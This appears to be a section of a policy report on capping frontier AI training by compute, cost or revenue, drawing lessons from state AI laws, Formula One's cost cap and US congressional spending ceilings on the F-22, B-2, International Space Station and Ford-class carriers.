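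Estimates of the 2025 cost of a training run at California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP are fairly consistent. *SB 53 FAQs* puts it in the high tens of millions of dollars, based on public information about chip and energy prices and the cost of building data centres. MIRI's figure of about $1 million for 1e24 FLOP, which uses rental prices, implies about $100 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, about $500 million for 5e26 FLOP, implies the same cost. None of these numbers comes from a developer's accounts. When *SB 53 FAQs* appeared, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above 1e26 FLOP, and neither had said what the runs cost.

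No comparable figure exists for the leading models of 2026. GPT-6 Astra was trained on at least 100,000 GPUs, which would cost at least $4.8 million a day at $2 per GPU-hour, and newer chips usually rent for more. The length of the training run is unknown, so this daily cost can't be converted into a total.

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. A ceiling on the cost of final runs would have left most of that money unrestricted.

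### Chips from the company itself or from an investor

Google designs its own AI chips, so it does not pay another company's profit margin on them. Suppose a developer can make a chip equivalent to an H100 for $10,000 instead of buying one for $31,250. If the cost of the chips is spread over four years, the hardware cost of the example run falls from $22 million to $7 million. Under a ceiling on recorded hardware costs, this developer could do about three times as much training as a competitor that bought its chips. The difference would be smaller if the rule also counted the cost of designing the chip, but the company would have to divide that cost among all its chips, including those it uses for other products.

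Other developers get their compute from companies that own part of them. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. An investor can charge a low price for compute and make up the difference through the value of its shares. It can also invest by providing compute instead of cash. The contract price may therefore be a poor measure of what the compute is worth.

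The cloud-price tests in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act ignore what the developer paid, which largely solves this problem. They work less well when few companies offer the chip. Google, for example, is the main seller of access to its own chips, so if a rule used the published price for those chips, Google could lower the measured cost of its training by cutting that price.

A law that counts real spending would need to replace such prices with estimates of what an independent buyer would pay. Casper and colleagues point out that financial accountants already do this when they estimate the "fair value" of assets. Casper and colleagues would also treat companies that formally develop a model together as one developer and add up their contributions.

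A developer could also divide its spending among several subsidiaries, each below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this manageable because courts and regulators already have ways to look past company structures, in banking and labour law, for example. They also expect such splitting to be obvious in an industry with so few large developers. New York's amended law adds together the revenues of all companies under common control. That would cover subsidiaries, but probably not a minority investor that sells its partner cheap compute. The law's definition of a "person" also includes groups "acting in concert", which might cover some of these partnerships, though a court would have to decide which.

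### Why later laws use revenue

State senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 1047, added the $100 million cost test in 2024 to show that the bill was aimed at only the very largest models. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes him saying he was "not looking to cover startups". His next bill, SB 53, began with only a compute threshold. In July 2025, an Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold, again to protect smaller startups, and lawmakers later raised it to $500 million in response to opposition.

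New York replaced its cost test mainly to match California, and its revenue test is identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

Revenue is easier to measure than training cost, though neither state seems to have dropped the cost test because it was too hard to measure. A company knows its revenue for the previous year before it starts training, and auditors check the figure anyway. Under an early version of SB 53, the state's attorney general would have had to consider these same qualities when updating the law's scope: whether developers could tell in advance if the law applied to them, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Outsiders would struggle to verify a training cost based on the developer's own estimate of the average cloud price.

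Revenue is a less direct sign of what a company is training. *More on SB 53* points out that the California test uses a company's entire revenue, not just what it earns from AI. So a supermarket chain that trained one large model would have the fuller duties, while a well-funded AI start-up might have only the basic ones.

A ceiling can't limit revenue, since that would restrict sales instead of training. Revenue could still determine which companies have to obey a ceiling on something else, but exempting start-ups would then create a serious loophole. SB 53 lets a developer with little revenue publish less information, whereas a ceiling with the same exemption would let it train a model that its larger competitors were forbidden to train, and investors would have a good reason to fund the training.

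### Two ceilings in Formula One

Formula One motor racing limits both spending and compute. Its governing body, the FIA, introduced a spending cap of $145 million per team in 2021. The cap excluded drivers' pay, the three highest-paid staff, marketing and travel, among other things. It has since risen to $215 million for 2026, partly because it now includes more kinds of spending. If a team buys from a related company, it must record the purchase at fair value, whatever price the two agreed. Each team submits its accounts by the end of March, with a report from an independent auditor, and the FIA's cost cap staff can then investigate.

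The sporting regulations separately limit wind tunnel tests and the computer simulation of airflow. Teams calculate their computer use from the number of processor cores, their clock speed and how long the simulation ran. The scale introduced for 2022 gave the leading team 70% of a standard compute allowance and the tenth-placed team 115%.

In October 2022, the FIA announced that Red Bull had exceeded the 2021 cap by £1.86 million, or 1.6%, making it the first team found to have overspent. Red Bull had wrongly left out or adjusted costs in 13 areas, including catering. The FIA accepted that the excess would have been 0.4% if the team had treated a tax credit correctly, and it found no bad faith. Red Bull paid a $7 million fine and lost 10% of its wind tunnel and simulation allowance for a year.

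The disagreement was largely about which costs counted, even though the FIA had written detailed rules for just ten teams, all of which had agreed to disclose their accounts to compete. The ruling came ten months after the season ended, and Red Bull's driver, Max Verstappen, kept his 2021 title. An AI regulator could copy the penalty by cutting a developer's compute allowance for the following year, but the developer would likewise keep the model it had trained with the extra money.

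## What happened when Congress capped spending on the F-22?

The F-22 Raptor is a stealth fighter developed to replace the US Air Force's F-15. Full-scale development began in 1991. In 1996 the Air Force, worried about rising costs, set up a team to re-estimate them, and the team concluded that production could cost $13.1 billion more than planned. According to *Tactical Aircraft* (2003), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, this finding led Congress to set spending ceilings. The ceilings left the number of aircraft open, much as a dollar ceiling on AI training would let a company decide how many models to train.

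### What the law said

Section 217 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105–85* (1997), the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, capped the total "obligated or expended" on the F-22 at $18.688 billion for engineering and manufacturing development and $43.4 billion for production. The government obligates money when it signs a contract or otherwise commits to pay, so the Air Force could not stay under a cap by delaying payments.

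The secretary of the Air Force had to adjust both ceilings for cost changes caused by inflation after 30 September 1997, or by compliance with federal, state or local laws enacted after that date. For example, the production ceiling would have risen if a new environmental law had made painting the aircraft more expensive, but not if an inefficient factory had raised costs. The section specified no price index and left the adjustment to the secretary, whose own programme it limited.

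GAO had to report by 15 March each year on whether development was meeting its goals and was likely to finish within its ceiling. The Pentagon and the main contractors had to give GAO the information it needed. Until GAO reported, the Air Force could commit only 90% of the money authorised for the F-22 that year. For fiscal 2002, when the administration requested almost $4.8 billion, the remaining 10% would have been about $480 million.

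This was a strong incentive to cooperate with the auditors, but it had two gaps. The last 10% of the money would be released once GAO submitted its report, even if the report warned that development would exceed its ceiling. The law also did not require GAO to assess the production ceiling, although it was more than twice as large as the development ceiling.

Both ceilings applied to money the Air Force had committed, not to forecast costs. It could therefore keep buying aircraft for years after its own estimators expected the total to exceed the limit.

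### Why the production ceiling fell

By late 1999 the production ceiling had dropped from $43.4 billion to $39.8 billion, even though the law adjusted it for inflation. The likely reason is that the Pentagon plans in then-year dollars, the prices of the year in which it will spend the money. A production budget that runs past 2010 therefore already includes an inflation forecast, and if actual inflation is lower than forecast, the adjustment reduces the ceiling. Work worth $1 billion at 1997 prices would cost $1.34 billion ten years later with 3% annual inflation, but $1.22 billion with 2%.

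The next change came from a dispute over the yearly budget. In July 1999 the House voted to cut $1.8 billion for the first six production aircraft. The Senate had already voted to buy them, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Remove F-22 Production Funds* reported. Congress eventually paid for the six aircraft mostly with research and testing funds. The Air Force then moved $1.575 billion from the production ceiling to the development ceiling, according to GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2001). The production ceiling fell to $37.6 billion, and the number of production aircraft fell from 339 to 333.

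The transfer left the combined limit unchanged, because one ceiling rose by as much as the other fell. It accounts for only about $1.6 billion of the $2.2 billion drop in the production ceiling, and the rest was presumably another adjustment for inflation. By 2003 the production ceiling was $37.5 billion, which GAO's summary from that year misleadingly gives as the limit Congress set in 1997.

### Estimates above the ceiling

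The Air Force's cost estimators and a separate group in the Office of the Secretary of Defense both estimated that production would cost more than the ceiling.

| Date | Production ceiling | Air Force estimate | Estimate by the Office of the Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1999 | $39.8 billion | $40.8 billion for 339 aircraft | $48.6 billion for 339 aircraft |
| Late 2000 | $37.6 billion | $39.6 billion for 333 aircraft | $46.6 billion for 333 aircraft |
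| August 2001 | $37.5 billion | $43 billion for 333 aircraft | $43 billion for 297 aircraft |

Much of the disagreement was about future savings. In 1999 the Air Force expected to save $10.2 billion through plans it had not yet carried out, while the Office of the Secretary expected $6.1 billion. The Office of the Secretary also assumed higher production costs before those savings.

The ceiling took $1 billion off the official cost estimate without making the aircraft any cheaper. The Air Force normally adopts the estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low, which in 1999 was $40.8 billion. Senior officials instead chose $39.8 billion, exactly the amount of the ceiling. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000) found that, by the Air Force's own calculation, the actual cost was twice as likely to be above that figure as below it. The officials said that the lower figure matched the budget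 for 2001 to 2005 and that estimates for later years were less certain.

GAO also calculated that if the higher estimate was right, the Air Force would have to give up about 85 of its 339 aircraft to stay under the ceiling. That is a quarter of the fleet, although the money would be only 18% short, because the last aircraft off a production line are usually the cheapest. A ceiling on total spending is therefore an imprecise way to control cost growth, because it eliminates the cheaper aircraft at the end, after the expensive ones have been built.

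In the summer of 2001, a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing, *F–22 Cost Controls*, on whether the savings plans were realistic. Its chairman, Christopher Shays, opened by noting that a Pentagon board would consider starting production in less than two weeks. In August the board reviewed an estimate of $43 billion, which was $5.4 billion over the ceiling, according to GAO. The Air Force still approved the start of low-rate production that month. This was legal because the Air Force had committed only a small part of the money. Its contracts through fiscal 2002 covered 31 aircraft.

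### Savings on paper and in practice

The Air Force and its contractors hoped to offset rising costs with cost-reduction plans, such as better manufacturing methods and cheaper ways of buying materials. They had about 1,240 of these plans by 2000. Their expected savings grew from $13.1 billion in January 1997 to $21 billion in mid-2000 and $26.5 billion in January 2001. The Pentagon acknowledged that the number and value of the plans had increased as cost pressures increased.

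GAO examined ten of the largest plans, which together promised $6.8 billion. It did not question six of them, but the other four, worth $5.6 billion, depended on decisions by Congress or the Office of the Secretary of Defense:

| Plan | Expected saving | GAO's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Have the contractor do major maintenance until at least 2008 | $2.6 billion | Might conflict with federal law, and might only postpone the cost |
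| Buy aircraft under a five-year contract | $1.5 billion | Needed approval from Congress |
| Share factories and suppliers with the Joint Strike Fighter, a newer aircraft | $1.05 billion | Depended on the schedule and size of another programme |
| Get titanium free from the national stockpile | $458 million | Would cost the stockpile money it could earn by selling the titanium |

Under the maintenance plan, the Air Force would have put off most of the cost of its own repair facilities until about 2012. The government would still have had to pay for them, but the cost would no longer have counted against the production ceiling, because the Air Force planned to buy the last F-22 in 2011.

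The titanium plan would have moved a cost to another part of the government. The Air Force wanted about 30 million pounds of titanium from the government's stockpile for free, which would have saved it $90 million. It hoped to increase the saving to $458 million by investing the money in further cost reductions, but it had not chosen any projects. GAO calculated that the government could have sold the titanium for about $60 million, so taxpayers would have saved only about $30 million of the initial $90 million.

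Other savings held up better. The four production contracts the Air Force had signed by early 2003 included $1.936 billion in savings, almost exactly as planned. The Pentagon's contract auditors had also reviewed 11 plans in late 2000 and raised no objection to eight. But those 11 plans made up only about 2% of the expected savings, and the auditors mainly checked the contractors' calculations.

Yearly budget pressure also made it harder to lower the program's long-term cost. Some cost-saving plans required the Air Force to invest in better production methods first. It spent $61 million less on these investments than planned in fiscal 2001 and $26 million less in fiscal 2002, because it needed the money to cover cost increases on the aircraft it was buying at the time. GAO warned that if the shortfall continued, the Air Force was unlikely to achieve $3.7 billion in later savings. The Pentagon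 replied that GAO had no credible evidence that such investments reduced costs, even though the Air Force was counting on them for $8.4 billion of its planned savings.

### How many aircraft would the ceiling buy?

Because the sum was fixed and costs were rising, Congress needed to know how many aircraft it would get, but the Pentagon took almost three years to provide a number.

From 1996 to 1998, the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress on major weapons included what F-22 production might cost if the savings plans failed. The Pentagon left this information out from 1999, soon after the ceiling became law. In August 2000, GAO recommended that the secretary of defence reconcile the number of aircraft with the ceiling and tell Congress what buying fewer would mean. The Pentagon called this premature and said its next strategy review, due in 2001, would deal with the question.

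After that review, the Pentagon's next two reports to Congress listed only how many F-22s the Air Force could buy for $5.4 billion more than the ceiling, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000). They did not include how many it could buy within the ceiling.

GAO also had trouble getting information. When GAO was preparing its 2001 report, the Office of the Secretary of Defense refused to hand over a cost estimate because it considered the document part of an unfinished decision. GAO had to take the figures from briefing papers. Section 217 required the Pentagon to cooperate with GAO's annual review, but the review only had to cover development, so the law helped GAO much less with production.

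In February 2003, GAO again asked the Pentagon how many aircraft it could buy within the ceiling. The Pentagon refused to say. It replied that it now followed a "buy-to-budget" approach, buying as many aircraft as each year's funds allowed, and that any forecast would be unreliable. GAO thought the new approach made the number more important, because the planned quantity could now change within months.

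After a hearing on 11 April 2003, a House subcommittee wrote to the secretary of defence on 23 April to ask how many F-22s the spending ceiling would buy. He replied on 30 June that it would buy only 216 to 218, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* (2003). The Air Force was planning to buy 276 at the time, and GAO's calculation from 2001 had implied 248.

The Pentagon had some basis for objecting to forecasting, since its estimates had changed repeatedly. But when a committee insisted, it could evidently produce a number and explain its assumptions within ten weeks.

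### How the ceilings ended

The development ceiling lasted about four years. By late 2001 it had risen to $20.4 billion, almost entirely because of the six aircraft moved from production to development. House and Senate negotiators on the fiscal 2002 defence authorisation act then adopted a Senate provision to remove the ceiling, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

Development was in trouble at the time. The Air Force had planned to use three aircraft for the flight tests required before operational testing, but one was doing most of the testing. The Air Force delayed the schedule in late 2001, and by early 2003 it expected to finish development in 2004 rather than August 2003. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Congress lifted the ceiling because it was about to constrain spending.

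The effect appeared a little over a year later, when the president's budget for fiscal 2004 moved $876 million from production, which had a spending ceiling, to development, which had none, to help pay for further cost increases. The budget also reduced the planned number of aircraft to 276. As a result, the production estimate fell from $43 billion to $42.2 billion, still well above the limit.

It is unclear whether Congress later repealed the production ceiling or let the programme end under it. The ceiling was still in force in June 2003, when the Pentagon calculated how many aircraft it would buy. In December 2004 the Pentagon cut the F-22's budget and planned to stop production after fiscal 2008, which made the ceiling much less important. Production went on slightly longer. Gertler (2013) reports in *Air Force F-22 Fighter Program* that the budget for fiscal 2010 proposed to stop buying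 F-22s and Congress agreed, by which time the Air Force had bought 195, including 18 for testing and development.

### Did the ceiling control the cost?

Between 2000 and 2006, the Pentagon cut the number of aircraft it expected to buy, while its estimate of the whole programme's cost, in then-year dollars, stayed roughly the same. In June 2000 it expected 341 aircraft to cost about $61.9 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The estimate was 279 aircraft for about $72 billion by June 2004 (Congressional Research Service, 2005), and 184 for about $65.2 billion in September 2006 (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

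| Date of estimate | Aircraft | Total cost | Average per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | 341 | $61.9 billion | $182 million |
| June 2004 | 279 | $72 billion | $258 million |
| September 2006 | 184 | $65.2 billion | $354 million |

Between 2000 and 2006, the total cost rose by 5% while the number of aircraft fell by 46%, so the average cost per aircraft nearly doubled. Inflation probably explains little of this, because a shorter programme involves fewer purchases in later years, when prices are higher.

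But the average overstates how much more it cost to build each F-22, because it includes development, which costs the same no matter how many aircraft the Air Force buys. If production had cost the $37.6 billion allowed in 2000, everything else would have cost $24.3 billion. That is $71 million per aircraft for a fleet of 341 and $132 million for a fleet of 184. Spreading that sum over fewer aircraft would therefore explain about $61 million of the $173 million increase. The rest presumably reflects more expensive production, further development work and the loss of the later aircraft, which would have been cheaper to build.

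These totals also don't show whether production spending alone stayed within its ceiling. Even in 2000, the total was about $4 billion more than the two ceilings combined, probably because neither ceiling covered work done before 1991.

The ceiling may still have prevented some cost growth. The Pentagon told GAO in 2000 that it had paid more attention to F-22 costs since Congress imposed the limits, and from December 1998 a senior official required quarterly briefings on the programme's costs. But the savings plans, the main effort to reduce costs, came from the Air Force's own review and were under way before the act passed. Nobody can say how much more the aircraft would have cost without the ceiling, because there is no uncapped F-22 programme to compare it with.

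### Did it reduce the number of aircraft?

The planned fleet shrank several times, but the ceiling was not the obvious cause of any of the reductions. The Pentagon's 1997 strategy review cut the plan from 438 aircraft to 339 some months before Congress set the ceiling. The reduction from 339 to 333 was an accounting change, since the Air Force still got the other six. The cut to 276 helped pay for development. The Pentagon's budget decision of December 2004 then ended production early.

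The ceiling could have limited the number of aircraft bought if the Air Force had kept to its plan for 276. Congress would then have had to raise the limit, repeal it or accept about 60 fewer aircraft. The Air Force bought 195, at least 21 fewer than the Pentagon had said in 2003 that the ceiling would allow. On those figures, yearly budgets ended F-22 purchases before the program reached the ceiling.

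## What did ceilings on other government programmes achieve, and what carries over to AI?

In 1993, Congress limited the B-2 stealth bomber programme to 20 aircraft and $44.4 billion, and the programme finished close to both limits. Congress later capped the cost of the International Space Station and of each new Ford-class aircraft carrier. Nobody could establish whether the station stayed within its limit, and the limit on the first carrier went up four times.

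### The B-2 bomber

The Air Force had already given up most of its planned B-2s by 1993. It originally wanted 133, according to GAO's *Status of the B-2 Bomber Program* (1990). In April 1990 the Pentagon proposed a fleet of 76, which GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1990) puts at $61.1 billion, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that production would stop at 20. The limit on numbers therefore made an existing decision law. It still mattered, because the bomber's supporters wanted more. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that they had fought for $125 million to study future bomber needs, so that buying more would remain possible.

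Buying fewer B-2 bombers saved proportionally less money. GAO's *B-2 Bomber* estimates that cutting the fleet from 75 aircraft to 20 could save $19.5 billion. If the remaining 20 cost $44.4 billion, the Air Force gave up 73% of the aircraft to save about 30% of the money. GAO also calculated that cutting five more would have reduced manufacturing costs by only $1.1 billion, or $220 million per aircraft. That is a tenth of the average cost, presumably because the Air Force had already paid for development and much of the production work.

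Congress also barred the Air Force from spending about $2.3 billion of its B-2 procurement funds until the Pentagon had delivered certifications and reports and Congress had passed another law releasing the money (GAO, *B-2 Bomber*, 1993). In October 1993 the secretary of defence certified that the programme had met 28 legal requirements on performance, financial controls, quality and cost reporting. GAO agreed except on the cost report, which it found inadequate. According to GAO, the Pentagon never revised the report and said that 758 pages of backup material were available.

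A year later the Air Force still believed it could finish within the ceiling, but GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1994) found that it had not documented the analysis behind this belief. More than half of the planned flight-test hours remained. But Congress had already appropriated $39.6 billion, or 89% of the ceiling, so only a small share of the planned spending could still overrun.

The Air Force then scaled back combat testing to control costs, according to GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1996). The Pentagon had also cancelled a missile intended for the B-2, and GAO noted that the cost of fitting a replacement might come from a separate budget and not count against the limit. By 1997 the estimate was $44.7 billion for 21 aircraft, according to GAO's *B-2 Bomber* (1997). This was 0.7% above the 1993 figure, but it included an extra bomber, a test aircraft that the Air Force converted for operational use, so it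 doesn't show whether the Air Force broke the cost limit.

### The space station

Section 202 of U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2000* (2000) limited what NASA could obligate to $25 billion for the International Space Station and $17.7 billion for the space shuttle launches needed to assemble it. Only the first $380 million of each launch's cost counted toward the second limit, so it worked more like a quota of about 46 launches than a spending cap.

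The act excluded several other costs:

- operations, research and crew return once the station was "substantially" complete, meaning that development made up 5% or less of its costs for the year
- shuttle missions whose payload was at least 75% research equipment by weight
- anything spent on making the shuttle safer or more reliable.

NASA could also exceed each limit by up to 20% to deal with specified problems, such as a foreign partner failing to deliver or a component being lost during launch. Section 202 did not adjust the limits for inflation.

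NASA's administrator had to account for the spending with every annual budget request, and GAO had to verify the accounts within 60 days. If NASA needed the extra 20%, its inspector general had to review the agency's explanation. As written, this was much stricter than the F-22 law, which required GAO to review only development.

GAO could not verify NASA's figures because NASA could not supply detailed support for them. NASA also failed to report obligations as the act required, according to GAO's *NASA* (2002). After an early audit, Senator John McCain said he had "no confidence in any of the cost data reported by NASA", SpaceNews reported. In *Compliance with Cost Limits* (2004), GAO concluded that it could not verify the amounts in the budget requests for fiscal 2002 to 2004, and that the fiscal 2005 request did not report obligations against the limits. Section 202 set no penalty for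 failing to report obligations or support the figures.

The estimated cost of completing the station rose from $25 billion to $30 billion, according to GAO's *Space Station* (2002). The increase happened to match the 20% allowance, but most of it came from problems the allowance was not meant to cover. GAO blamed poorly defined requirements, programme changes, delays and weak oversight. There is no verified final cost to compare with the ceiling.

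The cost growth also severely reduced the station's ability to conduct research, even though the act reserved about $455 million of the station's budget for research in fiscal 2001 and $452 million in fiscal 2002. The NASA Office of Inspector General points out that the cap was not tied to any particular requirements or design. NASA could therefore have complied by building a less useful station.

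### The Ford-class carriers

In October 2006, while the first Ford-class carrier was still being designed, Congress capped its cost at $10.5 billion and the cost of each later ship at $8.1 billion. Both caps could be adjusted for inflation and certain other factors. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ford (CVN-78) Class Aircraft Carrier Program* (2025) lists the laws that changed the caps, and O'Rourke's 2019 report of the same title describes two further increases by Navy secretaries.

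| Date and source of the cap | Gerald R. Ford | John F. Kennedy | Enterprise | Doris Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006, law | $10.50bn | $8.10bn | $8.10bn | $8.10bn |
| December 2013, law | $12.89bn | $11.50bn | $11.50bn | $11.50bn |
| November 2015, law | $12.89bn | $11.40bn | $11.40bn | $11.40bn |
| August 2017, Navy secretary | $12.91bn | $11.40bn | $11.40bn | $11.40bn |
| December 2017, law | $12.91bn | $11.40bn | $12.57bn | $12.57bn |
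| May 2018, Navy secretary | $13.03bn | $11.40bn | $12.57bn | $12.57bn |
| December 2019, law | $13.22bn | $11.40bn | $12.20bn | $12.45bn |
| **Cost in the fiscal 2026 budget** | $13.32bn (final) | $13.20bn | $14.25bn | $15.21bn |

The estimates for the three unfinished ships are 16% to 22% above the figures in the 2019 law. The law excludes spare parts and inflation after 1 December 2018, so nobody can tell from the published total whether a ship is within its cap.

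The Navy secretary also gained more power to change the caps. At first the secretary could adjust them only for specific reasons. In 2013 Congress added another reason, urgent problems found during shipboard tests, which the secretaries relied on in 2017 and 2018. The current section of the U.S. Code, *Ford-class aircraft carriers*, lets the secretary change any of the four caps 15 days after notifying and briefing the defence committees. The official responsible for building the ships can therefore raise their cost caps, and although the section requires a rationale, it sets no maximum increase.

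GAO also found that the cap left out some construction costs. According to its *Ford-Class Aircraft Carrier* (2014), the Navy's chances of delivering the first ship for $12.9 billion depended on postponing work and costs until after delivery. GAO suggested that Congress revise the cap to include all construction costs. The Pentagon rejected the idea and said the figure already included all the necessary funding, according to gCaptain's *Ford-Class Carrier Cost Overruns Appear Likely, GAO Says*.

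The Navy's estimates for the second ship, the John F. Kennedy, stayed suspiciously close to its cap of $11,398 million. The fiscal 2017 estimate was equal to the cap, and the fiscal 2021 estimate was $11,397.7 million. A year later the estimate rose by $532 million. GAO's *Ford-Class Aircraft Carrier* (2017) had already called the estimate unreliable and said it did not show that the Navy could meet the cap. GAO's *Case Study 4, 21* reports that nobody made an independent cost estimate for any ship of the class in the 11 years before 2015, although the programme received more than $15 billion in that time.

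### Nunn-McCurdy: a threshold for cost growth

The Nunn-McCurdy Act sets cost thresholds rather than ceilings for major weapons programmes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a "significant" breach occurs when the average cost per unit rises at least 15% above the current baseline estimate or 30% above the original one. For a "critical" breach, the figures are 25% and 50%. The Pentagon must report breaches to Congress. After a critical breach, the secretary of defence must review the programme and end it unless the secretary certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security.

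Programmes often survive large cost overruns. In 2010 the Pentagon certified the F-35 fighter, a communications satellite and an Army countermeasures system to continue, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-35's estimated total cost had by then grown to more than $328 billion. The fact sheet *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* objects that Congress learns of cost growth too late and that the defence secretary can reinstate a programme however large its overruns are. That decision therefore rests with the head of the department that wants the weapon.

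A limit on total cost encourages officials to buy fewer aircraft, while a threshold for unit cost discourages it, because a smaller order raises the average cost. Cutting the B-2 fleet from 75 to 20 lowered the total but raised the average from roughly $850 million to $2.2 billion, an increase several times what would count as a critical breach. The $850 million is an estimate, calculated by adding GAO's estimated saving to the 1993 ceiling and dividing by 75.

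A similar rule for AI could require developers to register the planned compute for each training run. If a developer registered 5e25 FLOP and reached 6.25e25, 25% more, it would have to stop and ask a regulator for permission to continue. This would catch runs that grew beyond their plans, but it would not stop a developer from registering 1e28 FLOP and using all of it.

### What the cases have in common

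Congress raised the carrier caps when costs approached or passed them, while the B-2 ceiling stayed close to the final cost. One likely reason is that Congress set the B-2 ceiling after it had already provided most of the money. By contrast, it had provided only $3.7 billion for the first carrier by fiscal 2007, or 35% of the original cap, and the hardest work was still to come. The space station fits this explanation less well, since NASA had reportedly spent about $20 billion by mid-2002 and its estimate still rose by $5 billion.

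There is better evidence that officials moved costs outside the caps' definitions. The carrier plan did this by postponing work until after delivery. The Navy also postponed fixing some defects in the F/A-18E/F fighter, whose development had its own cap. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1999), the delay helped the Navy stay under that cap but would increase the cost of buying the aircraft. For the B-2's replacement missile, GAO found only that the Pentagon might fund the work separately.

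Tight budgets also affected what the government got for its money, mostly in ways less visible than a smaller fleet. Managers kept the bomber, the station and the ship, but the Air Force reduced B-2 testing and the station lost research capacity. To save money on the first carrier, the Navy left out a backup engine, one of four in the system that stops landing aircraft. The Pentagon's testing office, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, says the missing engine would make the system more reliable.

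It is harder to say whether limits on numbers hold better than limits on money, because only the B-2 had both and it finished close to each. Number limits are easier to check, since anyone can count 21 bombers, while GAO was unable for years to confirm what NASA had spent. But Congress changes number limits too. Federal law requires the Navy to have at least 11 operational carriers, a minimum Congress lowered from 12 in the same 2006 act that set the cost caps. When the Navy expected to fall to 10 before the Gerald R. Ford entered service, it asked Congress for a temporary waiver and got it.

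### What changes when the money is private

Congress supplied the money for all these programmes and could stop them by refusing to supply more. An AI company spends its own revenue and its investors' money and, unlike NASA or the Navy, could raise more capital without asking Congress. So a government would have to enforce a ceiling through licences, court orders and penalties, as it does with quotas on private producers.

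A legislature should also find it easier to refuse more compute for a model than more money for an unfinished carrier. A carrier is useless until it is finished, and only one American shipyard can build ships like the Gerald R. Ford. That ship was 83% complete in late 2014, and Congress could hardly have abandoned it to defend a cap. Developers regularly save a model's weights during training, so a run that stops at the ceiling still leaves a working model, though a weaker one than planned. Investors in large data centres would still press for exceptions, as would officials who worry that a foreign rival will train a bigger model.

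The Navy secretary could raise the cap for one carrier without affecting anyone else's ship. AI companies compete with each other, so if a regulator let one exceed a ceiling, its competitors would demand the same, and the exception could soon become the new ceiling. But competitors would also have a strong reason to report violations, whereas the shipyard had no rival that could look at the Navy's accounts and complain.

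Ceilings on government programmes and on AI differ most in their purpose. Congress wanted the same aircraft or ship for less money, and the F-22's cost-reduction plans would have served that aim had they all worked. The equivalent in AI is algorithmic progress, which gets more capability out of the same compute and so works against the purpose of an AI ceiling. Even if every government programme had stayed within its budget, that would not show that a ceiling on compute or spending can limit what an AI model can do.

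A cap on AI training does what it was meant to do if it leaves a developer with a less capable model, whereas a spending cap that leaves the Navy with a less capable carrier has partly failed. The three programmes offer some evidence that tight budgets reduce what gets built. The Air Force cut combat testing and kept the bombers, and a developer short of compute may well reduce safety testing before it shortens the main training run.

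### Which lessons carry over

What a ceiling counts matters as much for AI as for carriers. If a ceiling counted only the compute used before a model's release, a developer could release an early version and finish training it afterwards, much as the Navy planned to finish its ship after delivery. The European guidelines treat whatever the original developer adds later as part of the same model, which would close this gap.

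Exclusions from a ceiling need their own limits. The station act set no maximum on the shuttle safety spending it excluded, but it capped the extra money for emergencies at 20%. A similar cap would suit an exemption for AI safety work, which is hard to distinguish from capabilities research. With a ceiling of 1e26 FLOP per model and an exemption of at most 20%, a developer could use 1.2e26 FLOP in total, however it classified the work. A developer that wanted to do more safety work would have to take the compute from its training allowance, so the percentage would need to be high enough to allow serious testing.

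The carriers also show that a law should say exactly how a ceiling is indexed, and that someone should publish the adjusted figure every year. Otherwise, a ship can cost 22% more than the amount in the statute without anyone outside the Navy knowing whether this is legal. A ceiling in FLOP avoids this problem because it doesn't need to be adjusted for prices.

Independent estimates are of little use without good records. The law required GAO to check NASA's accounts by a deadline, but NASA had no usable accounts to check. An AI regulator should therefore test a company's logging system before a large run begins. It would also have to work faster than GAO, which checked the station once a year, up to 60 days after the budget request. The 65-day training run in the earlier example could begin and end between two such checks.

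Congress gave the B-2 certifications some force by withholding $2.3 billion. The nearest equivalent for a private developer is a licence required to start a training run above a certain size. The licence should depend on the auditor's findings rather than the company's own certificate, because GAO's objection to the B-2 cost report had no visible effect on the Pentagon.

The power to grant relief from a cap should not belong to anyone who benefits from it. Neither the Navy secretary's control over the carrier caps nor the defence secretary's role under Nunn-McCurdy meets this standard. An AI law could let a regulator approve a small excess, such as 5%, and require a new act for anything larger. Emergency changes could also lapse unless they receive further approval, as in MIRI's draft treaty. Under the carrier law, by contrast, the secretary's change stands unless Congress reverses it.

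### If the government paid for the training

If the US government funded its own frontier training project, Congress would have most of the powers it had over the B-2. It could appropriate a fixed sum, withhold part of it until an auditor had approved the records, and refuse to provide more. Most of the constitutional questions about restricting a private company would not arise, because Congress would be setting conditions on federal money.

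An appropriation for AI could also limit compute directly by forbidding the agency to spend anything on a training run above 1e27 FLOP. The station act similarly barred NASA from using funds to develop an inflatable module as a replacement for planned parts of the station. A dollar limit alone would be weaker, because the same sum buys more compute as prices fall.

The station act also shows how an agency might get around such a rule. NASA could still lease an inflatable module from a company if it cost no more than the planned one and caused no delay or added safety risk. Under a similar exception, an AI agency could lease a model that a private developer had trained with ten times the permitted compute. The station's cost limit also covered only money obligated by NASA, so hardware that foreign partners paid for did not count. A cloud company could give a government AI project free computing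 time that would not count towards the project's spending limit. To be effective, the ceiling would have to cover all compute used for the model, whoever paid for it, and any outside model the project adopted.

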